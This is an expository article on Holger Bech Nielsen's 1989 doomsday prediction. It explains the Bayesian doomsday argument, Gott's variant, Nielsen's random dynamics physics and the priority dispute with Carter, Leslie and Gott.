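# Holger Bech Nielsen's 1989 version of the doomsday argument

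## The doomsday argument and how it works

Holger Bech Nielsen is a Danish theoretical physicist at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. He and John Rosendal Nielsen discuss his search for a fundamental theory of physics in *Holgers jagt på den fundamentale teori* (2020). In 1989 he published lectures on particle physics in which he also predicted that the human race would die out, or shrink appreciably, within a few hundred years.

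Later writers count this prediction as a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that the total number of humans is probably not vast. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page attribute the reasoning to the physicist Brandon Carter, the philosopher John Leslie, Nielsen, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott.

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) explains the idea without mathematics. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive today. If humanity dies out in the next century, people alive now will have held a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it goes on to colonise the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million will have lived when we did. Leslie thinks we should be reluctant to believe we are that exceptional when early extinction, a quite believable alternative,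 would make us ordinary.

### From numbered balls to birth ranks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains the logic with two urns in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. One urn holds ten balls and the other a million, with the balls in each numbered consecutively from 1. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a ball from it at random and gets number 7. Before the draw, the probability that this was the ten-ball urn was 50%. This is the prior probability of that hypothesis, meaning its probability before the evidence is considered. The chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the other. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior probability, which is 99.999% for the ten-ball urn.

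The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people and the numbers on them with birth ranks. The philosopher Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, defines a person's birth rank as the number of humans born before them, plus one. Estimates for people alive now range from roughly 60 to 100 billion.

Write N for the total number of humans who will ever live and n for one's own birth rank. If one may treat oneself as a random draw from all N humans, each rank is equally likely:

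$$P(n \mid N) = \frac{1}{N} \text{ for } n \le N, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(N \mid n) \propto \frac{P(N)}{N} \text{ for } N \ge n.$$

Totals smaller than one's own birth rank are therefore ruled out, and the prior probability of each remaining total is divided by that total. If one of these totals has a thousand times as many people as another, its probability relative to the smaller one falls by a factor of a thousand.

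Bostrom works through the argument with two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. He assumes that ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids leaves us optimistic, with a prior probability of only 5% for the smaller total, and that our birth rank is 60 billion.

| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 5% | 95% |
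| Chance of having rank 60 billion | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Prior × chance | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Posterior probability | about 98.1% | about 1.9% |

Any rank up to 200 billion would give the same posterior as 60 billion, since both hypotheses allow it and each spreads its probability evenly over all its ranks. For given priors, the posterior therefore depends only on the ratio between the two totals. Mogensen uses totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion with the same priors and also arrives at 98.1%.

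The result depends heavily on the prior, though. With the same two totals, a prior probability of 0.1% for the smaller one would rise to about 50%, and a prior of one in a million would rise to one in a thousand. Bostrom points out that a more realistic set of hypotheses, with more than two possible totals, would change the final numbers, but smaller totals would still become more probable relative to larger ones under any non-trivial prior.

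Leslie's own shift was much smaller than the textbook one. He began with a risk of about 5% that humanity would die out within five centuries, and he reports that he raised it to 40% after considering the dangers in light of the argument. That multiplies the odds by about 13, far less than the factor of a thousand in the textbook version. Part of the difference may come from his view, which Bostrom mentions and rejects, that the argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic.

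### The self-sampling assumption and the reference class

The controversial step is assigning a probability of 1/N to our place in the order of human births, where N is the total number of humans who will ever have lived. This treats us as if we had been picked at random from all those humans. Nobody picked us that way, so the assumption needs a justification. The rest of the calculation is less controversial, because Bayes' rule is a theorem and anyone can supply their own prior.

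Bostrom calls the premise that fills this gap the self-sampling assumption: one should reason as if one were a random member of all observers in one's reference class. In the simplest version of the doomsday argument, this class consists of all humans, past, present and future.

In the urn case, a good way to persuade a doubter is to ask what he would have thought after the draw but before he saw the number. He will have to grant that a ball from the ten-ball urn had a one in ten chance of being number 7, and the rest follows. We have never been in the equivalent position with birth ranks, knowing all the relevant facts about humanity's prospects but having no idea whether we came early or late.

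Bostrom tries to use extraterrestrials to construct a case in which we don't know our birth rank. Suppose scientists find strong evidence that our species is one of a million similar ones scattered through space and time. Then we don't know our rank among all observers. But we still know that we come about 60 billionth among humans, and if a sceptic insists on using that knowledge from the start, the probability never shifts towards early extinction. Bostrom leaves this objection unresolved. The self-sampling assumption may well be attractive, and it gives sensible answers in other thought experiments, but someone who declines to apply it to birth ranks has not made a mistake in probability. Other critics accept it but cancel the shift by adding the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

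The argument also requires deciding who belongs in the reference class, such as whether to count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence. Bostrom quotes Leslie as saying that we can count them if we want to know about their future too, and leave them out if we only care about people like us. Similarly, someone can estimate the number of red balls in an urn with balls of many shades, as long as he decides beforehand what counts as red.

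This freedom to choose a reference class is too broad. For example, you are among the first members of the class of everyone born on the same day as you or later. If you reason as a random member of that class, you should expect the world to end almost at once, and people born on any other day could say the same about theirs. Leslie replies, with a suggestion he credits to Carter, that the prior probability of the world ending in one particular week is so small that no absurd conclusion follows.

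Bostrom gives a case that this reply does not answer. In it, you are sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and on ordinary evidence you put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 25%. You belong both to the class of humans and to the class of humans who know about Crick and Watson. Your positions in the two classes are quite different, so the same 25% prior leads to two incompatible posteriors, as would any other prior.

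Mogensen doesn't think this defeats the argument. He says every inference from frequencies requires someone to choose a reference class, often without a principled reason, and we don't give up statistics because of that. This seems right, but it only answers the charge that the doomsday argument is uniquely arbitrary. Anyone who wants a number from the argument still has to choose a class, and the number depends on which one they choose.

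### Why the argument gives no date

The formula is expressed in births rather than years, so getting a date from it requires a forecast of how many people will be born each year, which the argument doesn't include.

If the total is 200 billion, 140 billion births are still to come. Bostrom considers a world population that levels out at 12 billion with a life expectancy of 80 years, which gives 150 million births a year. At that rate, 140 billion births would take a little over 900 years. If the birth rate fell to a tenth of that, they would take more than 9,000. Both timescales are compatible with the same posterior probability.

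For this reason Bostrom prefers to state the conclusion as a list of alternatives. Humanity may die out soon, or the population may fall so far that even a very long future adds few people. Our descendants may change so much that they no longer belong in our reference class. Or the prior for a small total may have been so low that a long and crowded future remains likely after the shift. If the number of humans is infinite, it is unclear what the argument amounts to. Nielsen's prediction already allows for a fall in population, since it includes the words "or shrink appreciably". But his "few hundred years" requires an assumption about future births that birth rank can't provide.

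### The Carter-Leslie form and Gott's form

Everything so far follows the Carter-Leslie form of the argument, which starts from an explicit prior that the user has to defend on empirical grounds. Leslie based his 5% prior on a survey of dangers including nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway warming, and particle accelerator accidents.

Gott instead treats the present as a random point in a span, and he applies the method to almost anything that has a beginning and an end. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, explains that if nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% probability that the moment falls between the first 2.5% and the last 2.5% of the thing's existence. At the start of that middle stretch, 1/40 of the span has passed and 39/40 remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of the stretch,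 the future is 1/39 as long as the past. With 95% confidence, then, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so this range is between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Bostrom's main complaint is that Gott's rule uses no prior. Someone whose gang plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, for example, would be foolish to estimate the monument's future from its age alone. Gott could restrict his rule to cases in which we know nothing else relevant, but then it would not apply to humanity, because we know a good deal about humanity's prospects. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, likewise find that certain versions of Gott's reasoning conflict with Bayesian updating.

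Gott had answered the objection about the missing prior before Bostrom raised it. P. Buch criticised the original paper in *Nature* in 1994 using a Bayesian analysis, which Gott adopted in his reply. He has since held that he assumes a vague prior, which expresses ignorance of the scale of the thing in question. He illustrates this with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller arrives in a town of unknown size, sees tram number 100 first, and has to estimate how many trams the town has. Jeffreys gives each total n a prior proportional to 1/n. The chance of seeing tram 100 is also 1/n, for any n of at least 100, so the posterior is proportional to 1/n². Summing this gives a probability of 100/N that there are N trams or more, which is 50% for 200 or more and 10% for 1,000 or more. The random-point rule gives the same figures.

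Gott's form becomes a special case of the Carter-Leslie form when P(N), the prior probability that N humans will ever be born, is proportional to 1/N. For a birth rank of 60 billion, it gives a 50% chance that the total stays below 120 billion and a 5% chance that it exceeds 1.2 trillion.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone should hold that prior about humanity. Gott argues that the vague prior is arguably the best we can do, because we have no data on the lifetimes of other intelligent species, and personal priors would be speculative and vary from person to person. The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts the rule only where one can identify no time scale. He also rejects the derivation, because something that lasts longer is more likely to be in progress when we look. Once we allow for this, learning its age only rules out total durations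 shorter than that age.

Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott 1,000 US dollars per dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not. Gott declined, and by 2008 Caves had confirmed that all six were dead. Gott objected that the oldest dogs are special by definition and that the rule works for a random dog. In support of the rule, its 95% range had proved right for 295 of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared in 1993 and wrong for 17, with one case still open.

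Caves does not dispute that sort of success. In any large sample chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives. But it doesn't follow that a particular dog of known age has an even chance of living to twice that age, and we know roughly how old humanity is. Caves seems to be right about this, and the Carter-Leslie form is safer to use because anyone using it at least has to state their prior.

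The two forms also tend to measure humanity's past and future in different units, which matters for Nielsen. Gott counts years. Under his rule, a species 200,000 years old has only about a 0.15% chance of ending within the next 300 years. Bostrom argues that one must count births instead, since the population has not been constant and a random human is more likely to live in a crowded century than in an empty one. Applying the same rule to 60 billion past births, with 150 million new ones a year, gives about a 43% chance of an end within 300 years.

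## Nielsen's lectures and the prediction of 1989

The prediction is one sentence at the end of the abstract of Nielsen's paper *Random Dynamics and Relations Between the Number of Fermion Generations and the Fine Structure Constants*, published in *Acta Physica Polonica B* in 1989 (pages 427 to 468). He writes that the main topic of his talks is a set of relations between the fine structure constants, which set the strengths of the three forces in the standard model of particle physics. He had published the relations in 1988 with D. L. Bennett and Ivica Picek, and he thought they fitted the measured values "surprisingly well".

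### Random dynamics and the three generations

The standard model has twelve matter particles, or fermions, in three families called generations. Nielsen and Nielsen point out that almost everything around us consists of particles from the first generation. Nothing in the model explains why there are two more. Physicists also have to measure the three fine structure constants, because the model doesn't fix them. The familiar value of about 1/137 for electromagnetism comes from combining two of them.

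Nielsen approaches such questions through a project he calls random dynamics. He assumes that the fundamental laws are so complicated that they are best treated as random, whereas most physicists who look for a fundamental theory expect it to be simple. He also assumes that which random laws nature has makes no difference to anything we can observe in practice. Kleppe (2004), in *Randomness in Random Dynamics*, suggests this might be because most of the structure present at very high energies disappears at the energies of our experiments, leaving only what nearly all complicated models have in common. The hope is that these common features include the known laws of physics. In practice, Nielsen sets aside one known law, keeps some of the others, and tries to derive the missing one. He concedes that deriving all of them from no assumptions is probably too much to hope for.

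Peccei, in *The Mystery of Flavor*, describes how the project derives the number of generations. Nielsen pictures space at extremely short distances as an irregular lattice, with randomly placed points and different forces on each link between them. Several copies of the standard model's forces survive this disorder, each acting on a single generation of fermions. The copies then collapse into one combined set of forces that acts on all the generations alike, a process Bennett, Nielsen and Picek call "confusion". The number of generations equals the number of copies that combine.

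The collapse also weakens the forces, which is how the fine structure constants come in. Bennett, Nielsen and Picek assumed that each copy began at a critical strength, above which the force would confine quarks and leptons at the scale of the lattice. They took that scale to be the Planck scale, where quantum effects of gravity should become important. If α is the fine structure constant of one of the observed forces, extrapolated to the Planck scale, and α_crit is the critical value for a single copy, then

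$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{crit}}}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{crit}}}{\alpha}.$$

On this account, the observed forces are weak because there are several generations. Picek (1992), in *Critical couplings and three generations in a random-dynamics inspired model*, similarly associates small fine structure constants with the strongest allowed critical couplings and a large number of generations.

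Each of the three forces gives its own estimate of N, and the estimates should agree on a whole number. They come out at 3.4, 3.5 and 3.1. Peccei finds this rather remarkable for such a simple theory, although he considers some of the assumptions questionable. He also sees no clear way to develop the scheme further, for example to explain how quarks and leptons get their masses. The agreement between the three figures is impressive, but they are less decisive as a count of generations, since 3.5 is as close to four as to three.

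Nielsen regarded the count of generations as a success. In *Random Dynamics, Three Generations, and Skewness*, a pair of talks published in 1992, he stresses that the group predicted that there are only three generations, and did so before experiments at LEP, the electron–positron collider at CERN, confirmed it. Physicists already had good evidence for three, so the risky part of the prediction was ruling out a fourth.

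### What became of the fits

Nielsen and his collaborators kept revising the calculation. In the 1990s they worked with the idea that nature chooses couplings at a point where several phases of the lattice theory meet, as several phases of water meet at its triple point. *Prediction for Nonabelian Fine Structure Constants from Multicriticality* applied this idea to the weak and strong forces. *Imaginary part of action, Future functioning as hidden variables* (2009) cites a 1996 work by Bennett whose title gives a later result, an inverse fine structure constant of 136.8 ± 9. The measured value for electromagnetism is 137.04, very close to the central figure, but any measurement between about 128 and 146 would have agreed with the prediction.

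The group's own models also gave reason to doubt the extrapolation to the Planck scale. Froggatt, Laperashvili and colleagues studied theories in which each generation of particles has its own copy of the forces, but only at very high energies. The value of N depends on how the fine structure constants vary with energy, and in these theories magnetic monopoles could appear near the Planck scale and change that variation.

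By 2024 the fit no longer used even the Planck scale. Nielsen (2024), in *Approximate SU(5), Fine Structure Constants*, fits the three constants with three parameters: an energy scale, a number of lattice layers that should equal the number of generations, and a coupling that he relates to a critical one. He writes that "formally we postdict the three fine structure constants", meaning that he derives values that were already known. Anyone can match three numbers with three freely adjustable parameters, so the result is only as good as the independent reasons for the parameter values. Nielsen has such reasons for the number of layers and the coupling, but the energy scale did not come out equal to the Planck scale, and he says that only "a very speculative story" could supply it.

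The work continues in two papers from 2025. *Ontological Fluctuating Lattice Cut Off* grew out of the same calculations and uses a lattice whose spacing varies greatly from place to place. *Could random dynamics derive quantum mechanics via the weak value?* extends the project to the foundations of quantum theory. After more than 35 years, the 1988 relations are still an intriguing pattern that no accepted theory explains.

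### The prediction

At the end of the 1989 abstract, Nielsen says he will also discuss a subject that is "in a sense not even physics", though random dynamics inspired it. He predicts that humanity should die out or "decrease appreciably in population within a few hundred years".

The abstract gives no cause of extinction, no probability, no premises, and no figure for what would count as an appreciable decrease. The derivation below is therefore a reconstruction and may differ from the one Nielsen gave in his talks. It uses the vague prior from Gott's form of the argument, proportional to 1/N for a total of N humans. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* gives slight support for this choice, since it mentions Nielsen alongside Gott as having introduced the argument independently of Carter and Leslie, "in somewhat different form".

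With that prior, the reasoning of the tram problem leads to a simple rule for the chance that the final total N will exceed k times n, the number of births so far:

$$P(N > kn) \approx \frac{1}{k}.$$

The 50% limit is therefore twice the births so far, and the 95% limit is twenty times.

To turn this into years, suppose that 60 billion people had been born by 1989, that births were running at 140 million a year, and that population and births were both growing by 1.7% a year. These are round figures for the late 1980s. The birth rate is consistent with Scientific American, which gives an average of about 130 million a year over the past four decades. If b is the current number of births a year and r the growth rate, the total reaches kn after

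$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 + \frac{r(k-1)n}{b}\right)$$

years. Another 60 billion births would take about 125 years, and the 95% limit would arrive in about 290 years. That is "a few hundred years". If births stayed at 140 million a year, the same two limits would lie about 430 and 8,100 years away.

So the time limit depends mostly on growth, as one can check by changing the prior. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* works out the posterior for any prior proportional to 1/N^s. From that formula, the chance that total births will exceed k times the births so far is 1/k^s, so a smaller s makes very large totals more likely. The table converts three such priors into years, using the 1989 figures above.

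| Prior proportional to | 1.7% growth: 50% limit | 1.7% growth: 95% limit | Constant births: 50% limit | Constant births: 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 185 years | 470 years | 1,300 years | 171,000 years |
| 1/N | 125 years | 290 years | 430 years | 8,100 years |
| 1/N² | 80 years | 190 years | 180 years | 1,500 years |

The 95% limit falls within 500 years for every prior in the table if growth is steady, but with constant births the longest limit is more than a hundred times the shortest.

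The number of past births affects the result much less than growth does. Scientific American uses 117 billion past births and a constant 130 million births a year, which puts the 95% limit 17,100 years away. If births instead grew by 1.7% a year from that level, the limit would be about 330 years away, only about 40 years later than the estimate based on 60 billion past births.

Under the 1/k rule, the chance that humanity outlasts a given date equals the number of births up to now divided by the number up to that date. The risk that humanity ends in any one year is therefore that year's births divided by all births so far. In 1989 that risk was about 0.23%. If births kept growing at 1.7% a year, recent births would come to dominate the total and the yearly risk would climb towards 1.7%.

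*Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* offers another possible source for such priors. If a population grows exponentially until a disaster strikes at random, the prior for the total number of people follows a power law. The exponent s is one plus the ratio of the yearly risk of disaster to the growth rate. With 1.7% growth and a yearly risk of 0.1%, s would be about 1.06, very close to the vague prior. Kopf, Krtouš and Page use power laws only as illustrations and don't claim that the true prior has this form.

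### Why the population may shrink instead

The problem with a forecast that relies on 1.7% growth is that 290 years of it would raise the population from 5.2 billion in 1989 to more than 700 billion. Hardly anyone expected that, with or without a doomsday argument, so a calculation that assumes it mainly shows that growth will stop.

But the population could level off instead of declining or dying out, a possibility that Nielsen's sentence leaves out. The chance of an end within 300 years would then be only a little over 40%. This is a serious risk, but it hardly justifies saying that the human race "should" be extinct or much smaller by then.

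Kopf, Krtouš and Page have the same difficulty explaining the "few hundred years". They argue that if humanity lasted longer than that "at present or growing populations", we would be unlikely to find ourselves among the small fraction of humans alive by now. This is right for growing populations. After another 300 years at 1.7% growth, people born by 1989 would make up a little over 4% of everyone born up to that point. With constant births, however, they would still make up about 59% after 300 years, and their share would take some 8,000 years to fall to 5%.

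Extinction alone would have been too strong a conclusion, because the argument limits births rather than years and so also allows Nielsen's second option, a fall in population. Humanity could survive for another 100,000 years within the 95% limit of 1,140 billion further births if there were on average at most 11.4 million births a year, about 8% of the 1989 figure.

A steady decline also gives roughly the right timescale. If annual births fall by a fixed percentage forever, their total is still finite and equals the current number of births per year divided by the yearly rate of decline. Starting from 140 million births a year, a decline of 0.23% a year leads to 60 billion more births, which is the 50% limit, and halves the population about every 300 years. This fits the words "decrease appreciably in population within a few hundred years" well, without assuming runaway growth.

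This may be a coincidence, and the fit holds only at even odds. The 95% limit would allow a much slower decline, with the population halving about every 5,600 years. If Nielsen reasoned along these lines, he was predicting what was more likely than not, and the abstract's wording is too confident.

### How random dynamics could lead to the prediction

Nielsen says that random dynamics inspired the prediction, but the abstract doesn't explain how. The project's 1985 programme paper is titled "The random dynamics project or from fundamental to human physics". The *Proceedings to the 10th Workshop 'What Comes Beyond the Standard Models'* (2007) list it together with the 1989 lectures. "Human physics" probably means physics on the scale that people can observe, not the physics of human populations.

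The most likely link is typicality. Kleppe describes a random state as "typical", with no distinguishing features, and compares it to an untidy room. There are far more ways for a room to be untidy than tidy, so someone who knows nothing about a room should expect it to be untidy. Random dynamics applies similar reasoning to the laws of nature, where one expects whatever holds for almost all complicated models. By the same reasoning, a person would expect to be born at an unremarkable point in human history. If humanity goes on growing for many centuries, we are among the first few per cent of all humans, which would be atypical.

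The prior may be another link. Nielsen told John Rosendal Nielsen that any specific assumption about physics beyond the reach of experiment is almost certainly wrong. Someone who thinks this way might well prefer a vague prior for the total number of humans to a detailed forecast of wars and epidemics.

The analogy is weak at an important point, though. In physics, Nielsen has a reason to think that the details of the fundamental laws don't matter, because most of them should disappear at low energies. No comparable process makes a person's birth rank typical. One has to assume that it is, and critics of the doomsday argument dispute this self-sampling assumption. The fits to the fine structure constants couldn't support the prediction either, even if they were perfect, because they depend on couplings at a critical value, which has no bearing on how many people will be born.

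### Where and when Nielsen gave the talks

Nielsen mentions "my talks" in the abstract but does not name the occasion. The best candidate is the Cracow School of Theoretical Physics, a yearly meeting that began at Turbacz in 1961 and moved to Zakopane, in southern Poland, in 1962. It was founded to review important particle physics results from the previous year or two. Nielsen's paper is the last in the fifth issue of the journal's 1989 volume, ending on page 468. The sixth issue starts on page 471 with an 84-page contribution to the school's 28th meeting, held from 31 May to 10 June 1988.

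The format also fits, since the fifth issue contains lecture material besides Nielsen's, a set of three lectures on particle physics and cosmology. A CERN library record dates the proceedings, *28th Cracow School of Theoretical Physics*, to 1989, the year his paper appeared.

None of this proves that he spoke at Zakopane, because he and his co-authors were presenting the same physics in many places at the time. Nielsen gave a talk on confusion and the number of generations at Ahrenshoop in East Germany in October 1986, and the group contributed papers on related work to the proceedings of a workshop in Beijing in July 1987 and of another meeting on 5–9 July 1988. The abstract doesn't establish when he spoke, either. It cites the 1988 letter by volume and page, so Nielsen wrote or revised it after the journal had assigned those numbers, but that could have been months after he spoke. If the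 talks were at Zakopane, he presented his prediction in public about a year before it appeared in print.

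## Who was first, and was Nielsen independent?

If Nielsen presented the doomsday argument in talks at Zakopane in 1988, he would also have been about a year ahead of Leslie, who gave the first clear account of it in print in 1989. Carter had thought of the argument years earlier but left it largely unpublished, and Gott published his version in 1993. Who was first therefore depends on whether "first" means having the idea, presenting it in a talk, publishing it or setting it out clearly.

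| | Had the idea | Spoke about it | Printed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | about 1981 | in lectures, probably by 1983 | 1983, in part at most |
| Leslie | after hearing of Carter's argument | by November 1990 | May 1989 |
| Nielsen | by early 1989 at the latest | probably in 1988 | 1989, perhaps also in May |
| Gott | 1969, for the general method | unknown | May 1993 |

### Carter's lectures and his 1983 paper

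In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom writes that Carter "was first, but did not publish on the issue". His earlier essay, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), dates the idea to "some fifteen years ago", or about 1981. Fifteen is a round figure, so the date could easily be off by a year or two.

Kopf, Krtouš and Page say that Leslie expanded on "largely unpublished lectures" by Carter, and for these lectures they cite Carter's 1983 paper in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. The word "largely" suggests that some of the argument is in that paper, whereas Bostrom's "did not publish" suggests that none of it is. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, seems closer to Bostrom, since he gives references for Nielsen, Leslie, Gott and Bostrom but names Carter without one.

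None of these writers treats the 1983 paper as a full statement of the argument, so Carter's priority rests mostly on other people's reports of his lectures and conversations. These reports are fairly good evidence. Leslie says he had heard rumours of Carter's discovery before he wrote about the argument, and he had more to gain than anyone from keeping quiet about that. In 1994 Carter also sent Kopf, Krtouš and Page a long response to a draft of their paper. He objected to the word "doom", but they continued to credit him with the argument.

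Gott has a claim to an earlier date if the general method is enough. Poundstone (2019), in *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, writes that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, the summer after he finished at Harvard, when the wall was eight years old. Gott told a friend that it would stand for at least another two and two-thirds years but no more than 24, a range from a third of its age to three times its age. His rule gives that range a 50% chance, and the wall came down 20 years later.

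But Gott's forecast about the Berlin Wall was not yet the doomsday argument, and Poundstone doesn't say when Gott first applied the method to the human race. Bostrom knew about the visit to Berlin, which Gott describes in his 1993 paper, and still put Carter first. That seems right if the question is who first drew a conclusion about human extinction.

### Two publications in 1989

Leslie's six-page article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in May 1989. He also included the argument in his book *Universes*, which came out the same year. Kopf, Krtouš and Page cite a single page of the book.

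Nielsen's lectures appeared in the fifth issue of *Acta Physica Polonica B*. If the journal was monthly, that was the May issue, and the two men may have published within weeks of each other. The issue number doesn't prove when copies reached readers, so it isn't enough to establish who was first.

Another paper in the same volume gives a rough idea of when Nielsen's manuscript reached the journal. *Dynamical symmetry breaking in superstring scenario*, a three-page letter by Sładkowski and Mańka (1989), arrived on 22 November 1988 and appeared in the third issue. If that was the March issue, publication took a little over three months. The same interval would put the arrival of Nielsen's manuscript in late January 1989. One short letter is weak evidence for how long a 42-page set of lectures took, but the lectures would probably have needed more time, which would make the arrival date earlier.

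Nielsen is therefore very unlikely to have got the argument from Leslie's article. There is also no reason to think that Leslie took it from Nielsen, because Leslie already knew that Carter had a similar argument. They also published for very different readers, Leslie in a bulletin for the Canadian nuclear profession and Nielsen in a Polish physics journal.

Leslie has a much stronger claim to having given the first clear account than to having been first by a few weeks. Bostrom credits him as "the first to clearly enunciate it in print". *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated reading list, marks one elementary item as the "very first exposition" of the argument in print. That item is almost certainly one of Leslie's two publications, because Nielsen's paper is 42 pages on fermion generations and fine structure constants, which few people would call elementary.

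### Did Nielsen only hint at the argument?

In his 1998 literature review, Bostrom calls Nielsen an independent co-discoverer but adds that he "only hinted" at the argument in print. This only partly fits the abstract, where Nielsen states his conclusion openly in one sentence, with a time limit and an exclamation mark, but leaves out the reasoning. A reader who had never met the doomsday argument could not work it out from that sentence.

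The lectures themselves may go further than the abstract. Nielsen says in the abstract that he will discuss the prediction, and there is some sign that he explained it. Poundstone gives humanity an even chance of dying out within about 760 years at the current birth rate, then credits Nielsen with pointing out that a sharp fall in the birth rate could postpone the end. This point isn't in the abstract, where Nielsen offers a fall in population as an alternative to extinction without saying that it would delay extinction.

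If Poundstone has the attribution right, Nielsen had seen that the argument limits births, not years. Someone who had reached a pessimistic conclusion without working through the argument would probably have missed that distinction. The attribution would also make "only hinted" too harsh and support reading the prediction in terms of births. But Poundstone wrote 30 years later for a general audience, and he may have expanded the abstract's "decrease appreciably in population" into a point of his own.

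On either reading, Leslie still gets credit for the first clear exposition. He wrote about the argument for its own sake, while Nielsen added his prediction to talks on another subject.

### The citation to 1981

In his 2002 chapter, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that the argument "appears to have been conceived" by Nielsen and cites "Nielsen 1981". He no longer refers to lectures from 1989. If a 1981 publication does contain the argument, Nielsen was in print two years before Carter's paper and eight years before Leslie's article. He may even have had the idea as early as Carter did.

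There are good reasons to doubt this. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* cites only the 1989 lectures for Nielsen's discovery. In the same paragraph as the 1981 date, Bostrom puts Carter first and credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print. If he had found a full version of the argument from 1981, he would surely have said so.

The 1981 date could be a mistake for 1989. It could also refer to an earlier work in which Nielsen said something suggestive about the human future, or to one about random dynamics that doesn't discuss extinction. The cautious wording "appears to have been conceived" would fit any of these. Without a passage from 1981 that states the argument, the citation isn't enough to show that Nielsen preceded Carter, and 1989 remains the earliest secure date for his prediction in print.

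### Could Nielsen have heard it from Tipler?

Bostrom's second qualification, made in 2002, is that the physicist Frank Tipler might have influenced Nielsen. If he did, Nielsen's discovery would no longer count as independent, because Tipler knew about Carter's argument and talked about it. Tipler passed the rumour on to Leslie. Kopf, Krtouš and Page cite a private communication in which Leslie also credits Tipler with naming the doomsday argument.

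So the idea could have passed from Carter to Nielsen without appearing in print. But Bostrom doesn't say that Tipler and Nielsen ever discussed it, or where the suggestion came from. It may have come from Leslie. In a footnote, Bostrom lists well-known supporters of the argument, including Tipler and Nielsen, and cites a personal communication from Leslie as his source. Leslie had learned of the argument from Tipler, so he might have wondered whether Nielsen had too.

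The suggestion also fits badly with the date of 1981. If Carter had the idea in about 1981 and Nielsen published it that year, Tipler would have had to pass it on almost at once, whereas a publication date of 1988 or 1989 would have left plenty of time. Anyone who takes the Tipler story seriously therefore has a further reason to think the citation is wrong.

Nielsen's own account suggests instead that he arrived at the prediction independently. He says in the abstract that considerations of random dynamics inspired it, and he mentions no one else. That omission is weak evidence, because the three publications he cites in the abstract are all by himself and his collaborators, and he might have acknowledged a conversation with Tipler elsewhere in the lectures. Still, the abstract contains the only statement from the time about how he arrived at the idea, and the origin it gives is plausible,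 since random dynamics already relies on reasoning about what is typical.

Other people seem to have found the argument on their own. *The Doomsday Argument* lists Gott, the physicist Stephen Barr and Saar Wilf as independent discoverers. Barr and Wilf came to it later, when they might have picked it up from the existing literature, and Bostrom relies on what Wilf told him. Gott's case is stronger because of the Berlin Wall. If several people can reach the argument independently, we need less evidence to believe that Nielsen did.

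Kopf, Krtouš and Page wrote in 1994, without expressing any doubt, that Nielsen and Gott had each discovered variants of the argument independently, and they kept the sentence when they revised the paper in 2012. They were well placed to hear about the argument's history, since they had long discussions with Leslie and received lengthy responses from Carter, Leslie and Gott. But they don't thank Nielsen, the fourth discoverer they name, for a response, so they may have inferred his independence from the lectures. The physicist Ken Olum also calls Nielsen's version independent in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, but he wrote six years after their first version and may have followed them.

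Nielsen probably did find the argument himself. His own brief explanation supports this, as does the judgement of three physicists who knew most of the people involved, and Leslie's article came too late to help him. The case against it is an unsourced suggestion that he might not have. Tipler could still have mentioned the idea to him at a conference. Nielsen was still publishing in 2025, so someone could ask him.

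### Who gives Nielsen credit

Nielsen doesn't seem to have claimed priority himself, though other people claimed it for him. He lists the 1989 lectures among the references in his 1992 talks, but presumably for their physics.

Kopf, Krtouš and Page gave Nielsen the most credit, calling it the "Carter-Leslie-Nielsen-Gott doomsday argument", though they misspelled his first name as "Holgar". Bostrom's 1996 essay mentions only Carter, Gott and Leslie when it introduces the argument. Two years later, Hanson listed Nielsen second, after Carter and before Leslie. The rest of his list is chronological, so he may have thought Nielsen came before Leslie, but their publications date from the same year, so the order may mean nothing. Olum's 2000 abstract lists all four, with Nielsen last.

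Poundstone revived Nielsen's credit in 2019. He describes Gott, Nielsen, Carter and Leslie as scholars who formulated the argument independently, but this can't be quite right for Leslie, who had heard about Carter's discovery. In a Q&A about his book *The Doomsday Calculation*, he wrongly calls Nielsen an astrophysicist. His account is good evidence that people still include Nielsen in the story, but not that anyone had re-examined how he came by the idea.

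Philosophers have mostly left Nielsen out when naming the argument. Mogensen writes of the "Carter-Leslie Doomsday Argument", and *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes two main versions in the literature, one endorsed by Leslie and the other due to Gott. In the popular press, Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* credits Carter and Gott.

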